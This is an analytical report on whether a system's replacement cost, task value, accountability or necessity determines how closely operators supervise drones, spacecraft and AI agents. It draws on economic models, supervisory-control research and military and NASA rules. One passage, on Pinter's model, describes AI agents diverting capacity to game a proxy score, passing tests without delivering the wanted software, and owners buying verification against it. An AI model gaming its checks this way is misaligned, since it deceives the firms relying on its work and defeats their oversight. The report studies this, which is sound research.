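# How the cost of losing a system shapes how much autonomy operators grant it

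## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

People who operate drones, spacecraft, trading programs, industrial robots and AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks) must decide how much each system may do before a person checks it. Engineers were already writing about this choice in the 1970s, for remote-controlled undersea machines. A natural guess is that operators supervise systems that are expensive to lose and let cheap ones run by themselves. If so, AI agents should get very little supervision, because few systems cost less to lose.

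Two cases from opposite ends of the price range seem to support the guess. In July 2025 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to count small drones as "consumable commodities, not durable property", since they resemble munitions more than airplanes (Department of Defense, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, 2025). By December the department was asking manufacturers whether they could make about 300,000 drones quickly and cheaply (Lopez, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, 2025). At the expensive end, human drivers have planned Mars rover routes for 28 years as chains of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. In December 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory let a generative AI model choose the waypoints for the Perseverance rover for the first time, and engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the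 rover before sending them (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

The drone and the rover are weaker evidence than they seem that the cost of losing a system shapes its autonomy. The drone order mostly concerns bookkeeping, purchasing and testing, and a commander willing to lose a drone may still not let it choose where to go. The rover also differs from the drone in many ways besides price. Mars is on average about 140 million miles away, so a radio signal takes over twelve minutes each way and live steering is impossible. Engineers plan the rover's drives more closely than almost any other machine's, but nobody can step in while it is driving.

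### What an operator stands to lose

"The cost of losing the system" covers at least three kinds of loss. Replacement cost is what the operator pays for another system. Mission loss is the value of the task or opportunity lost with it, such as the pictures a scout drone would have brought back. Outside harm is damage the system does to anything other than itself and its task, such as people, property, data or markets. These losses can vary independently. For example, a hypothetical $1,000 drone inspects a power line and could black out a town if it hit the wires. If the drone's price falls to $100, the operator loses $900 less per crash, but the harm to the town from a blackout stays the same.

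Military buyers call a reusable system "attritable" if it is cheap enough that its loss is acceptable. The term considers only the owner's loss and not the harm to other people, such as when a drone crashes into someone's house.

Accountability is the degree to which a named person or firm must explain a failure, pay for it or be punished for it. It can strongly affect people who care little about the price. In October 2024 Breaking Defense reported that some US soldiers hesitated to fly small drones because a dead battery or a gust of wind could lead to an investigation into lost "non-expendable property". They feared being held responsible for the loss, even though they would not have paid for a replacement. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority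 to give a machine.

### Autonomy and supervision

From here on, autonomy means how much a system may decide and do before a person must approve, correct or stop it. Supervision means human attention to a running system, whether someone approves actions beforehand, watches them happen or reviews them afterwards. For fleets, the most convenient measure of supervision is the supervision ratio, the number of systems one person supervises at a time.

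A system with little supervision may still have little freedom, because other things can restrict it. A hard limit is a technical bound that works whether or not anyone is watching, such as a fence around a robot, a spending cap, or a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). An automated reviewer is a program, often an AI model itself, that approves or blocks another system's actions in place of a person. An operator who installs either one may stop watching for reasons unrelated to how cheap the system is.

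The word "may" in the definition of autonomy matters. Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. They use "over-trust" for giving a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant and "under-reliance" for giving it less. Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers, which NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage, rather than fully using the rovers' own capabilities, because failure would have been so costly. This is about as direct a statement as the literature offers that costly failure leads operators to grant less autonomy. However, it is only a passing illustration, and its "cost of failure" combines the price of the rover with the loss of the science it would have done.

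*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) likewise separates a software agent's autonomy from its capability. It treats autonomy as a decision the agent's developers make and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must ask before every step.

An operator can also grant a system autonomy in some functions and withhold it in others. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, gives the example of a self-driving car that finds its own way to a destination the passenger has picked. Scharre also compares a land mine with a toaster. Both are simple mechanical devices that run without a human once someone has set them, and the difference in danger comes entirely from the task. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International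 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats mobility, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems and management of the machine's own condition as separate functions.

Irreversible actions should be listed separately. Safin and Balta write in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice, regardless of who approved it. Human approval does not make a payment easier to recover. They therefore distinguish an agent's autonomy from its "agency", meaning what it can perceive and affect. In one of their examples, a fully autonomous agent scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot change any official record. In another, an agent can update records and send formal notices, but a person triggers each step.

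Operators might decide whether a system can steer itself based on its price, but decide whether it can fire a weapon, make a payment or delete data based on the possible harm to others. This complicates any claim about how much autonomy cheap systems get, and a study that reports only one overall level of autonomy would not show the difference.

### The classic scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out the best-known scale, which has ten levels for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person stops it. At the highest level, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*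 (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale with separate levels for four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A system can therefore be much more automated in one function than in another. Under this model, designers choose the levels by considering first how the automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, then its reliability and the costs of an action's consequences. Replacement cost can count only as one of those consequences.

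The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, has since recommended dropping the debate over levels of autonomy, arguing that a mission consists of many changing functions, each of which people and computers may share differently at any moment. Bradshaw and colleagues agree and add that the levels do not form a consistent order, since it is often unclear which of two actions counts as "higher". The scales are still useful as vocabulary, but they are weak measurements, so comparing a level-six drone with a level-four spacecraft would mean very little.

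### What it costs to lose an AI agent

It is easy to misjudge the cost of losing an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "AI agent". OpenAI emphasizes that agents complete tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Feng and colleagues define an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models and acts within some environment, which at least distinguishes the agent from the model.

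A company trains a model once, at great cost, and then runs as many copies as it has hardware for. An agent run is one instance of a model carrying out one task with tools. An operator who ends a run loses the computing already used and any unsaved work, but can start another run immediately. The closest hardware parallel is a drone crash, which destroys one airframe but leaves the expensive design intact. The high cost of training therefore gives a company good reason to guard the model's files but almost no reason to watch any particular run. Ending a run also doesn't undo its effects, such as deleted files.

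### Four explanations

Operators might supervise a system in proportion to what it would cost to replace, or in proportion to the value of its task. If replacement cost determines supervision, operators will grant a system more autonomy when its price drops, even if nothing else about the job has changed. If the value of the task determines it, a cheap drone on the one flight that matters will get a careful pilot, and an expensive machine on a routine errand will get less attention than its price would suggest. NASA's careful approach to driving rovers fits both explanations equally well. R&D World traces that approach partly to the rover Spirit, which became stuck in soft soil in 2009 and which NASA eventually gave up trying to free, but losing the rover also ended its mission.

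If supervision follows accountability, operators should supervise a system closely when a regulator, court or commander will hold a particular person responsible for a failure, and supervise it little when nobody can be blamed, however much the system cost. Harm to outsiders would affect supervision mostly because the law tends to hold people responsible for injury and damage. Some operators surely also supervise because they do not want to hurt anyone. Distinguishing that motive from fear of blame would require cases of harm that nobody could trace to its source, and such cases are rarely recorded.

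Necessity is different because it depends on what people can do rather than on the stakes. When humans are too slow to follow a trading program, too far from a spacecraft or too few to control a swarm, the operator must either grant autonomy or give up the job. Bradshaw and colleagues describe an early example in NASA's Remote Agent, software to direct spacecraft on distant planetary missions. Its designers left humans out of the loop because the round-trip signal delay would have kept the craft from responding to urgent problems. Spacecraft are expensive, so a decision based on price alone would have favored less autonomy.

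The four ideas often imply the same amount of supervision for a given system. In the invented cases below they differ, and each entry gives the amount one would expect if that factor alone determined it.

| Case | Price | Value of task | Accountability | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap agent run on a minor chore, able to alter customer records for which the firm must answer; staff have time to check each step | Light | Light | Close | Close |
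| Cheap scout drone on a decisive flight; good radio link; nobody answers for its loss | Light | Close | Light | Close |
| Costly satellite with a minor task in a fleet too large for its staff; the operator answers for collisions | Close | Light | Close | Light |
| Unique, costly probe an hour's signal away; the agency must answer for its loss | Close | Close | Close | Light |

"Close" under necessity means only that people could supervise closely, since necessity gives them no positive reason to bother.

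### Why the causes are hard to separate

Real systems seldom separate as neatly as the rows of that table. Expensive machines tend to be large, so they do more damage when they fail. They also tend to have valuable jobs and senior people who must explain a loss. A finding that operators watch costly systems closely would therefore fit three of the four explanations. Among cheap systems, price and necessity both reduce supervision. An operator who can afford a hundred drones in place of one may not have a hundred pilots, so each drone will get less attention even if the operator cares about every one. Causation can also run the other way, because someone who intends to leave machines unattended has good reason to buy cheap ones.

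The available kinds of evidence get around this to different degrees. A mathematical model can show how much supervision would pay for itself under stated assumptions, but not whether anyone behaves that way. Official rules show what authorities require, though practice may differ. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, since the researcher can change one stake and keep the rest constant, but they usually involve small sums and volunteers who have no career to lose. Records of systems in use capture real behavior with all the causes mixed together, and surveys collect the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they act on. Incident reports can show that a cheap system can do expensive damage, but hardly ever how many similar systems ran without trouble. Price calculations show what supervision an operator could afford.

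The strongest evidence would come from a system that became cheaper while its task, dangers, rules and staff stayed the same. The drone order of 2025 comes close to isolating accountability instead, because reclassifying a drone as a consumable changes what a soldier must answer for without changing the drone's price. But the Department of Defense eased purchasing, testing and training rules in the same document, so if soldiers flew more freely afterwards, the reclassification could explain only part of the change.

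## Models of how much supervision is worth paying for

One short calculation can hold all four explanations at once. Suppose an operator runs a system for an hour, and p is the chance that it fails in that hour. A failure costs the operator the replacement cost A, the mission loss M and a share s of the outside harm H. The share is 1 if the operator must pay for all the damage and 0 if other people simply suffer it. Without supervision, the operator loses p × (A + M + sH) per hour on average. Supervision that prevents a share r of failures saves that fraction of the loss. If supervision costs c per hour, it pays when

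p × r × (A + M + sH) > c

Price enters the model through A, the value of the task through M, and accountability mostly through s. Necessity enters through r, which is close to zero when people are too far away or too slow to intervene. Supervision is then a waste of money, however much is at stake.

### An invented example

Suppose a system fails about once in a thousand hours (p = 0.001), a supervisor catches half of the failures (r = 0.5), and an hour of the supervisor's time costs $50 (c = $50). This example leaves out mission loss for now.

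| Case | Loss the operator bears | Worth of an hour's supervision | Does it pay at $50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 drone, no outside harm | $700 | $0.35 | No |
| $30 million aircraft, no outside harm | $30,000,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| $700 drone, $1 million of outside harm, operator pays all | $1,000,700 | about $500 | Yes |
| $700 drone, $1 million of outside harm, operator pays 5% | $50,700 | about $25 | No |

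The top two rows match the natural guess about cheap and expensive systems because only the system's price is at stake. In the third row, the drone is as cheap as before, but supervising it is worth ten times what the supervision costs. If the drone's price fell from $700 to $70, an hour of supervision would be worth only about 32 cents less, because the price is only one part of what could be lost.

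With these numbers, supervision becomes worth its cost once a failure costs the operator $100,000 in total, regardless of what is lost. A scout drone whose pictures are worth $100,000 to a commander meets that threshold even if it endangers no one. The system's price, A, has a strong effect only when it makes up most of the total. If A is 90% of what the operator stands to lose, halving it reduces the benefit of supervision by 45%, but if A is 1%, the reduction is only 0.5%.

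The variables also aren't independent. Cheap machines may well break more often, which raises p and makes supervision more valuable. But the drone in the top row would need to fail about once every seven hours before a $50 supervisor paid off. The rule also assumes that the operator cares only about average losses. A firm that a single accident could ruin might reasonably pay more.

A bigger practical problem is that p is hard to estimate when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, under conditions like the ones the system will face. Old records can help in routine office work. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a simulated agent built from a multinational's records of 251,734 purchasing cases. The agent takes whichever step most often followed in the same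 situation in the past. The frequency of that step in the older records predicted how often the agent would match the newer ones, to within 3.4 percentage points on average. But when situations were described in detail, about 12.5% of decisions still had fewer than 1,000 precedents. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, 1,000 precedents would contain about one failure.

Pal and Bhattacharya's cost formula assigns one cost to a step the agent takes alone, a higher cost to a step it passes to a person, and a penalty to each mistake it makes alone. Minimizing the total one step at a time gives the basic rule with r set to 1: pass the step to a person if the chance of a mistake times the penalty exceeds the extra cost. They instead use a cruder test, in which the agent passes on a step if the situation is rare in the records, if past cases went many different ways from that point, or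 if the transaction is worth a lot of money. The price of the agent is not part of the test.

### How often to look

The discussion so far has assumed that an operator either pays for supervision for the hour or does without it. Many supervisors can instead choose how often to check a system, such as every minute or once a day. In 1970, Thomas Sheridan, who later devised the ten-level scale with Verplank, published a model of how long a supervisor should wait between checks.

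In Sheridan's model, a supervisor tries to keep a control setting matched to a changing condition, such as the temperature in a furnace. Each look reveals the current condition, and the supervisor resets the control to the best value for it. As time passes after a look, the range of values the condition could have reached widens, and the expected payoff from the old setting falls. The supervisor must choose how long to wait between looks before knowing what any look will show, so the calculation averages the payoff over everything a look might reveal (statisticians call this preposterior analysis). The supervisor then averages the payoff over the wait, subtracts the cost of one look divided by the length of the wait, and chooses the wait with the best result.

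A simplified version shows how the stakes affect the best interval between looks. Suppose the rate of loss is zero just after each look and then rises by k dollars per hour every hour, as happens, for example, when the condition wanders at random and the loss grows with the square of the error. If the supervisor looks every T hours at a cost of C per look, the average cost per hour is kT/2 + C/T, which is lowest when T is the square root of 2C/k. With a $5 look and k equal to $10, the supervisor should look once an hour. If the stakes fall a hundredfold, so that k is 10 cents, the best interval is ten hours.

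Under Sheridan's model, a system with a hundredth as much at stake should still get a tenth as many checks. The basic rule, with its fixed $50 charge, would drop supervision altogether once the stakes were low enough. This makes Sheridan's model a better guide for people who can divide their attention into small amounts, but only where trouble builds up gradually, since an hourly check would not stop a drone from hitting a wire without warning.

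People may check a system more often than the model recommends. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a randomly driven signal and paid for each sample. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were optimal. The result comes from a single laboratory task, but it suggests that low-stakes systems could get somewhat more attention than they warrant.

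### Preventing a failure or limiting the damage

Operators can also pay to make failures less harmful. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) treats both as alternatives to market insurance. Most supervision is self-protection, because it is meant to prevent failures. Backups and many hard limits are self-insurance. A spending cap, for example, limits how much of the wrong thing an AI agent can buy, but doesn't make the agent less likely to order it.

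Supervision and hard limits compete for the same money, because preventing a loss is worth less once the loss is small. If the $700 drone can do $1 million of damage and its owner must pay for all the damage, supervision is worth about $500 an hour. A hard limit that confines the drone to an area where it can't destroy more than $50,000 of property reduces that to about $25 an hour, so a sensible owner installs the limit and stops supervising the drone.

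Supervision was also worth $25 to the owner who paid for only 5% of the damage, so both owners make the same calculation and let the drone fly unattended. The difference for the neighbors is large. The confined drone does $50 of expected damage per hour, which its owner pays for, while the unconfined one does $1,000, of which its owner pays $50. The number of systems running without supervision therefore indicates little about how much danger they pose, unless one also knows what limits are in place.

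Buying cheap equipment, as militaries do when they choose attritable drones, is a kind of self-insurance, but it reduces only the owner's loss.

Ordinary insurance can either encourage or discourage care. In Ehrlich and Becker's algebra, as set out on the blog Healthcare Economist, a fair price for each dollar of cover is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a loss. This price falls as the customer takes more care. An insurer who can see whether someone is watching the drone can therefore charge less when someone is, which gives the owner a reason to pay for supervision. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way. Insurance then tends to reduce care, since its main effect is to "narrow the differences between incomes in different states", here an hour with a crash and an hour without one. An owner with full cover would gain nothing by supervising if the insurer couldn't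 observe it.

### How many machines one person can run

The $50 in the example buys a supervisor who watches a single system. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, robotics researchers at Brigham Young University, worked out how far one person's attention can stretch. They used two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The number of robots one person can run, which they called fan-out, is

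neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone flies acceptably for nine minutes on its own and then needs one minute of help, its operator can look after nine others while it flies, for a total of ten. This total, called fan-out, is an upper limit on the supervision ratio. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula, because some machines have to wait when several need help at once. With two minutes of waiting for every minute of help, the same operator can manage only four drones.

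Sharing a supervisor changes the result of the basic rule. If ten drones share one $50 operator, supervision costs $5 per drone, and the owner who pays for only 5% of a $1 million accident now finds it worthwhile. Supervision would still be barely worthwhile if divided attention cut the share of failures caught from 50% to 10%. Making drones more self-sufficient can therefore lead an owner to supervise machines that previously had no supervision, because one operator can cover several of them.

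Fan-out measures how many machines one person can handle, but not whether the supervision is worth paying for. The stakes affect it by changing what counts as "acceptable" performance. An owner who doesn't mind losing a few drones can tolerate worse flying, so each drone can go longer without attention. Stretching the neglect time from nine minutes to nineteen doubles the fleet per operator, even if the drones are no better. A high supervision ratio could therefore mean either that the machines are very reliable or that their owner doesn't much mind losing them.

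### When someone else bears the loss

The result in the example depends heavily on the share s, and the law doesn't simply set s at 1. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analyzed one reason in a 1986 article on injurers who are "judgment proof", meaning that they have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. A court can order a company to pay $1 million, but a company with $50,000 will pay only $50,000, which is the 5% share in the example. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, such a company takes only as much care as it would if the most harm it could cause were $50,000. It also runs its dangerous activity too often, since it doesn't bear the full cost.

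Shavell found that a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took too little care, works better than strict liability when injurers have limited assets. In the invented example, the company with $50,000 in assets can expect to lose about $50.70 an hour if it doesn't supervise its drone, mostly in damages. If it does supervise, it owes no damages for the failures that still happen. It pays $50 for the supervisor and expects to lose another 35 cents in crashed drones, so supervising is slightly cheaper. Under strict liability, the same company wouldn't supervise until its assets reached about $99,300. But if courts excuse a careless company whenever supervision would not have prevented the accident, negligence gives it no more reason to supervise than strict liability does.

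Poverty lowers s, but s can also be low because victims never learn what hurt them or each lose too little to bother suing. A legislature can raise s by requiring operators to hold minimum assets or carry insurance. But compulsory insurance improves supervision only if insurers can tell which operators are supervising, for the reason Ehrlich and Becker gave.

The person who decides whether to check an AI system's work is often an employee whose stakes differ from the employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. The paper calculates the benefit of checking much as the basic rule does, but includes repairs. It multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance that the worker notices the error and by the net value of a repair, which is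 the value of a successful repair minus the effort of redoing the task. Checking is worthwhile if this product exceeds the effort of checking.

In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker delegates it without checking, because this saves 2.5 units of effort and loses only 1.4 in expected success. The employer loses 2.6 units in expected success and values the saved effort at only 0.75, so it would rather the worker did the task by hand. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes will not find checking worth the effort, even in cases where the employer would want it.

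The worker in this model is fully rational and knows how good the AI is. Huang and colleagues also show that the choice is usually all or nothing, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates. A tiny improvement in the AI can therefore move someone from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them. An organization could suddenly lose a lot of human attention this way, even if its rules and the cost of failures stay the same.

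Individuals can also be more cautious than their organization wants. The model would predict this for the soldiers who feared an investigation over a lost drone.

### Bosses with too much to check

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into finding out which projects are good. If the boss finds out, the boss picks the project. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because even a project chosen to suit the subordinate is better for the boss than a blind guess or no project.

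A boss's best possible project is worth $1,000, for example, and the one a subordinate prefers is worth $900 to the boss. If the subordinate finds a good project 90% of the time, a boss who approves the subordinate's choice without investigating can expect $810, so becoming informed is worth only $190. If the subordinate finds one half the time, becoming informed is worth $550. Bosses therefore supervise subordinates less closely when they are competent and want similar things, which looks a lot like how people come to trust a reliable machine.

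Overload also shifts real authority to subordinates, even though the organization chart stays the same. A boss with many subordinates has less time to study each one's projects and so approves more proposals unread. Aghion and Tirole argue that this can be good for the boss, because subordinates work harder on their ideas when they expect to be overruled less often, and that a boss may even choose to have more subordinates than one person can oversee.

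A drone will not fly any better because its pilot is busy, so the argument about effort doesn't carry over well to machines, but the argument about attention does. Someone who must approve 200 agent actions an hour has 18 seconds for each and can hardly do more than glance at most of them. On paper these agents have very little autonomy, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms they hold most of the real authority. This result depends on how many decisions each person must make and how good the agent's proposals usually are, not on the price of the agent.

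### Will people keep up with AI agents?

Two economics papers from 2026 examine whether firms will check AI agents enough, and they reach different conclusions. Both use the term "verification", which in this report's terms is mostly supervision by reviewing an agent's work after it is done.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will do more and more work that people can't afford to check. In their model, every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify, which equals the checker's wage times the time until the true result is known, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Waiting counts as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the outcome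 until the result is known.

Firms automate a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and verify the result when checking costs less than their "verification budget", the most they will pay for safety. Some tasks are worth automating but cost too much to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". As computing power increases, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply approaches 100%, but human time and experience still limit the share that people can check.

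They also expect experience to shrink, because people acquire it by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the model, experience settles at the amount of routine work and deliberate practice people do, divided by the rate at which they forget. If agents take half the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much at the same wage.

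The verification budget corresponds to the left side of the basic rule, so it rises with the share of the harm that the firm must bear. Catalini and colleagues predict that expert checkers will stay in fields like healthcare, finance and defense, where failures are costly to the firm or regulators are demanding. They expect the budget to collapse where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak. In an extension of the model, firms that bear only part of the harm verify less than would be best for society, and their effort approaches zero as their share of the harm does.

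This conclusion needs several assumptions, some of which seem much safer than others. It is hard to dispute that computing power can grow faster than the supply of experienced people, but less clear that automated reviewers can't fill the gap. The model includes such reviewers, and they make checking cheap, but Catalini and colleagues assume that the reviewers share many of the blind spots of the agents they review, without measuring how many. This overlap greatly affects how many errors go unnoticed. If an agent errs on 10% of tasks and a reviewer independently misses 10% of those errors, 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed, but if the reviewer shares all the agent's blind spots, 10% do.

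The treatment of wages is also awkward. In the core model the wage is fixed, so checks become more expensive as experience declines. But in the explanation of why experts are costly, wages rise faster than experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per check and a loss of experience would make checks cheaper. A shortage of experts could still raise wages overall, but the core model takes both wages and verification budgets as given, so it doesn't cover how either would respond to a shortage.

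Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements does let wages respond in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that improves its "proxy score", for example passing a performance test without delivering the software the firm wanted. The owner knows what the agent values but can't dictate the split. However, the owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the agent less inclined to chase the score.

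Pinter finds that if diversion hurts only the firm where it happens, owners buy slightly too much verification, and everyone would be better off if all firms cut back a little. When one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work, so the firm hires more people at the going wage and makes more money. But if every firm does the same, they compete for a fixed number of workers and wages rise. Useful AI work is then less profitable than each owner expected, and because the agents also care about profit, they resume some of the diversion. Each owner therefore loses part of the benefit it paid for.

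Shared risk can reverse this. In Pinter's full model, diversion anywhere raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each firm is too small to affect that chance noticeably, so its owner ignores the firm's effect on it. More verification would make the common loss less likely. It would also make future profits safer, which gives agents everywhere more reason to do useful work. These benefits may or may not exceed the wage effect, so owners might buy too much verification or too little.

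In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 37% of capacity and a common loss would destroy half of output. The paper's formulas then give a wage effect of about −0.006 and a combined risk effect of about +0.024, so owners in this example buy too little supervision. Shared risk would have to be roughly a quarter as strong for the wage effect to outweigh it. Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is at most 1.3% a year. These figures are language models' opinions and are weak evidence about real firms, but they indicate that the shared risk could be small enough for the wage effect to matter.

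A firmer result from Pinter is that moving a little money from AI capacity to verification, starting from what owners choose for themselves, makes people better off whenever there is some shared risk, provided that the risk doesn't reinforce itself too strongly. Useful output doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. A regulator who is unsure whether firms verify too little could be more confident that firms should run somewhat fewer agents and check them better.

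The two papers disagree less about outside harm than their conclusions suggest. When firms bear all the harm they cause, Catalini and colleagues' extension produces no shortfall in verification, and Pinter's model produces a small excess. When much of the harm falls on others, Catalini and colleagues always find too little verification, and Pinter often does. They disagree more fundamentally about what verification requires. Pinter's firms can buy as much as they like, at a rising price that doesn't depend on how many experienced people there are. In Catalini and colleagues' model, verification uses up human expertise that money can't quickly replace. Pinter's assumption is closer to the truth if automated reviewers are good and fail in different ways from the agents they check. If they fail in the same ways, the shortage of human checkers is the more serious concern.

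Neither model includes the cost of replacing an agent that fails. In Catalini and colleagues' account, cheapness still reduces supervision, because cheaper agents take on more tasks while the number of people able to check them stays about the same or falls.

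## Official rules: when supervision depends on price and when on harm

Several official rules take a system's price into account. Rule writers have to name something an inspector can check, such as a dollar amount, a weight or a type of use, and their choice is evidence of what the institution thinks care should depend on. The evidence is imperfect, because they often choose a quantity because it is easy to measure. Many of their rules also govern how thoroughly engineers test a system beforehand, or who is responsible for it afterwards, rather than how closely anyone watches it run.

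### NASA's risk classes

NASA sorts its robotic missions and instruments into four classes by how much risk it will accept, from Class A (very little) to Class D (a lot). *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads* (NASA, 2024), which contains the current rules, lists four things for officials to consider when choosing a class. The last column below shows which failures the spacecraft's design must tolerate.

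| Class | Priority | Planned lifetime | Complexity | Life-cycle cost | Failures the design must tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | Over 5 years | Very high | High | Those that would ruin the mission, injure people or cause collateral damage |
| B | High | 3 to 5 years | High | Medium to high | Much the same as Class A |
| C | Medium | 1 to 3 years | Medium | Medium | Those that would injure people or cause collateral damage; others at the project's discretion |
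| D | Low | Under 1 year | Medium to low | Medium to low | Only those that would injure people or cause collateral damage |

Life-cycle cost is broader than replacement cost because it includes designing, launching and running the spacecraft. NASA sets no dollar boundaries between the classes, and no single criterion determines a mission's class, so a ten-year mission could be in Class C and a two-month mission in Class A. Officials may also consider whether they could fly the mission again or do the research some other way, which is the criterion closest to how replaceable a spacecraft is.

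As missions get cheaper and less important, NASA stops requiring protection for the mission itself but still requires it for everyone else. Missions in every class face the same rules on orbital debris, launch-range safety, nuclear material and contamination of other planets. In the terms of the basic rule, the care NASA demands varies by class on account of A and M, but not H.

NASA's science directorate has a standard list of assurance requirements for Class D missions, so each project doesn't have to draw up its own. Project managers who don't want to follow the list must submit a plan showing how else they will meet the objectives. Officials can also accept more risk than Class D allows, or decline to classify a mission, but the common safety rules still apply.

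These classes mostly determine the engineering work done before launch to lower the chance of failure. They don't set how many people must watch the spacecraft afterwards, so a Class D satellite could have cheaper parts than a Class A one but just as many controllers.

### Dollar thresholds for accidents and losses

The US military grades accidents partly by what they cost. According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025), an accident is Class A, the most serious, if it causes at least $2.5 million of damage, destroys a military aircraft, or leaves someone dead or permanently and totally disabled. Class B starts at $600,000 of damage, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and Class E covers anything below that. Within days of a Class A accident, the command assembles a board of investigators under a senior officer, which has about thirty days to report.

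The same mechanical fault can therefore lead to a month-long investigation if the aircraft is expensive and a much shorter one if it is cheap. But a death leads to the full investigation regardless of what the equipment cost.

The Department of Defense has raised the cost threshold for Class A, its top class of accident, as equipment has become more expensive. In a 2009 memo, the department said it had doubled the threshold from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 because rising equipment prices had made accidents of similar severity cost more. It then doubled the threshold again, to $2 million (Department of Defense, 2009). The department seems to have used dollars as a rough measure of how bad an accident was, since it would have had no reason to drop a $900,000 accident from the top class if it cared about the money itself.

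Army rules on lost property tie accountability to price more directly, with more senior officers handling the loss of more expensive drones. Breaking Defense's *Army to soldiers* (2025) describes a memo the Army was preparing on when commanders could write off a lost drone. If nobody had been negligent and the drone carried no sensitive parts, a lieutenant colonel could write off one worth less than $10,000, and a colonel one worth less than $250,000. A general would decide on more expensive drones.

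The alternative was a formal investigation into whether a soldier should pay for the loss. Each investigation cost the Army about $8,000 to $9,000 in the investigator's time, roughly four times the price of a $2,000 drone. That expense could make sense only if the threat of investigation made other soldiers take better care of their drones, but the Army concluded that it had made them too careful. Some left their drones unused, and an Army colonel said that soldiers might put themselves at risk in combat zones to recover a downed drone and avoid the paperwork.

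### The drone memo of July 2025

The Pentagon's drone order went further by classifying all drones under 55 pounds as consumables. The Department of Defense also let colonels and navy captains buy these drones, approve them for operation, and test and train with them, but not delegate that authority. It removed small drones from the joint minimum training standard and gave weapons review boards 30 days to answer requests to arm the drones. The defense secretary wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Breaking Defense reported that the changes were partly meant to stop property rules from keeping units from training realistically.

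These changes loosen control over the people who use drones, but only one line of the memo authorizes any autonomy for the drones themselves. It lets the same commanders test non-lethal autonomous small drones in controlled environments, in coordination with the base commander. Defense One's *Drones are now bullets* suggested in its headline that the policy might "accelerate robot warfare". The policy might do so, but only indirectly, by making drones plentiful.

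The Marine Corps rules that put the memo into practice let Marines expend small drones more freely but keep some kinds of accountability. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) explains that the Corps used to regard small drones as merely attritable, whereas "consumable" implies that their loss is intended. The consumable label covers drones that units buy or build themselves. Operators still need training, and the Corps mostly requires specialists for drones over 20 pounds. Units must still report injuries, deaths, property damage and unintended losses. A commander who approves a drone that breaks the law on foreign parts may also be held accountable.

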